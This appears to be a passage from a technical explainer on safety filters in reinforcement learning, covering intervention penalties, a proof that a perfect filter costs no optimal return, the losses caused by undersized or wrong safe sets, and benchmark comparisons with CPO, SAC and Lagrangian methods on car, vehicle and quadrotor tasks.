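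In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. But a policy that draws its actions at random will sometimes propose an unsafe one near the edge of the safe set, so the penalty pushes it away from the edge. This may be why penalties slightly reduced A2C's return in Markgraf and colleagues' obstacle task, where the best path runs close to the obstacles. Penalties helped A2C on the other three tasks.

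Subtracting a penalty from the reward is not enough to correct the policy update, because the algorithm still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Earlier researchers added the penalty directly to the policy's training loss. This moves an unsafe proposed action only to the edge of the safe set, and it does not account for later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total future penalty from the proposed action. Its slope does not pass through the filter, so it can move proposed actions into the interior of the safe set.

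On every task with TD3, at least one of these two remedies matched or beat the environment-side design with penalties, when each method used the best of four penalty weights. However, the policy-side design took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because the algorithm has to differentiate through the filter's optimization problem. The environment-side design with a penalty is therefore a sensible default.

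A penalty on interventions applies only once the policy has proposed something unsafe. In 2014 Akametalu and colleagues tried a way to warn the learner earlier. In a simulation, a cart on a track had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it 0.25 m from the centre, without moving more than 0.5 m from the centre in either direction. The motor could push with up to 25 newtons, and the safety calculation allowed for a disturbance of up to 5 newtons. They changed the learner's cost from C to

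C − 0.002 log(V − V_L),

where V is the safety value and V_L is the level at which the safety controller takes over. The added cost grows without limit as V approaches V_L. Its slope is 0.002/(V − V_L), which is 100 times as steep at a margin of 0.001 as at 0.1. It therefore has little effect in the interior but steers the learner away from the edge.

The learner ran for 100 seconds with and without the added term. With it, the safety controller took over less often and the learner learned the swing-up sooner. One run of each version is weak evidence, but the result fits the paper's explanation. A learner that ignores the safe set keeps driving the system towards the set's edge, where the system switches rapidly between the two controllers or stalls. Learning also slows down because the safety controller overrides the learner's actions so often.

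### What a perfect filter costs

These experiments leave open whether a filter limits the return an agent can eventually reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit it. A perfect filter is based on the maximal safe set, changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the set, and always substitutes a safe one. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the dynamics, rewards and filter never change, and that the same filter stays on after training.

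The proof compares two Bellman equations. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. With the filter in place, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }.

The filter leaves every safe action unchanged and turns every unsafe one into a safe one. Trying all proposals therefore produces exactly the safe actions, and the equation becomes

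V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

This is the equation for the best policy that never fails. Discounting makes its solution unique, so the best value with the filter equals the best value among policies that never fail. A learned policy whose return is within ε of the best return with the filter is therefore also within ε of the best safe return.

The safety requirement itself can still reduce performance. Suppose the car starts 100 m from the wall at its top speed of 20 m/s. Without braking, it would reach the wall in 5 seconds. The fastest safe run takes 7 seconds, 3 coasting and 4 braking. By the theorem, a perfect filter adds nothing to those 7 seconds.

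The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns, and it assumes an algorithm that converges to the best policy. Convergence has been proved for Q-learning with finitely many states, for example, but not for neural network training in general. Action aliasing doesn't change which policy is best, but it can prevent an algorithm from finding that policy, as the failed TD3 runs show.

### When the filter's set is too small or wrong

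Most of the proof still works for a smaller set, if that set is controlled invariant and every episode starts in it. The learner can then reach the best return available to policies that stay in the smaller set. Yun and colleagues prove a similar result for their filter, with which the learner finds the best safe policy only if that policy meets the filter's conditions.

The lost return can be permanent. If an engineer assumes the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² when they deliver 5, the filter makes the car start braking 50 m from the wall. The fastest permitted run then takes 7.5 seconds instead of 7, and more training cannot recover the half second. A barrier filter can also permanently lower the return even with the exact safe set, because it rules out some safe actions in the set's interior.

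The argument fails if the smaller set isn't controlled invariant, because the system may reach a state where the filter permits no action. It also fails for methods that recompute the safe set during training. After each update, the same proposed action can have a different effect, so some of the learner's earlier experience is out of date.

An outer approximation is worse, because the filter may let the car coast until a crash is certain. The learning algorithm may still converge, but in an environment that contains crashes. A reward for quick arrival that ignores crashes would lead the policy into the states that the filter wrongly treats as safe. If a crash ends the episode and all further reward, the policy can learn to brake earlier than the filter requires, but it would learn this through the crashes that the filter was supposed to prevent.

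### Filters and expected-cost methods on the same tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In Goal, the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter took over when a learned safety value fell below a threshold. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car nearly stopped within 100 steps without a collision.

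The experiments compared these filters with CPO and with an ordinary SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. The violations in the table come from the first 100,000 training steps on Goal and the first 150,000 on Circle. Each result covers five training runs.

| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Final return, Goal | Final return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with simulation | 0 | 0 | about equal | highest |
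| Filter with learned value | fewer than SAC or CPO | fewer than SAC or CPO | about equal | lower |
| SAC | second most | most | about equal | lower |
| CPO | most | second most | about equal, after longer training | lower, even after longer training |

The filters therefore did not reduce return on these tasks, and the learned one, though imperfect, prevented many violations. But the comparison excludes the training of the fallback policy and safety value, which took 2 million simulated steps (20 times the budget for Goal), and any violations during that training. One filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, so this training need not be repeated for each task. None of the methods used equations for the dynamics, but the filter with zero violations could run the simulator ahead of each action. On a real robot, its predictions would contain errors.

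The step budget also favours SAC over CPO, which needs a large batch of new runs for every update.

Yun and colleagues compared final policies on the quadrotor's loop and on a driving task. In the driving task, a vehicle had to stay in its lane while following a weaving path that went outside it. The errors below are typical distances from the path, measured sideways for the vehicle.

| Method | Model of the dynamics | Safe episodes, lane | Error, lane | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Error, quadrotor |
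|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their filter, used in training | exact | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Simulation-based filter, added after training | exact | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Barrier filter, used in training | exact | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step | none | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, penalty of 1 per unsafe step | none | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
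| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty | none | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | none | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

CPO and the Lagrangian method failed in 30–70% of episodes despite a cost limit of zero. On the quadrotor, CPO's error was about seven times the loop's 1.5 m radius, so it had not learned the task and is a weak baseline. Yun and colleagues started their own method and the fixed-penalty agents from a policy that could already fly the loop, but they don't mention doing the same for CPO.

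The large fixed penalty is a more informative comparison. It used no model, yet its worst violation on the quadrotor was 4 mm, and its errors were smaller than the barrier filter's on both tasks. A badly designed filter can therefore reduce performance more than a penalty does. However, the penalty gives no safety guarantee during or after training.

Neither study shows whether filters need more computing time than expected-cost methods. Oh and colleagues compare training steps, and Yun and colleagues give times only for their own method. On one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Training the task policy through the filter then took 4.35 hours for the vehicle and 12.75 hours for the quadrotor. The trained vehicle policy took 0.34 milliseconds per decision, including the filter.
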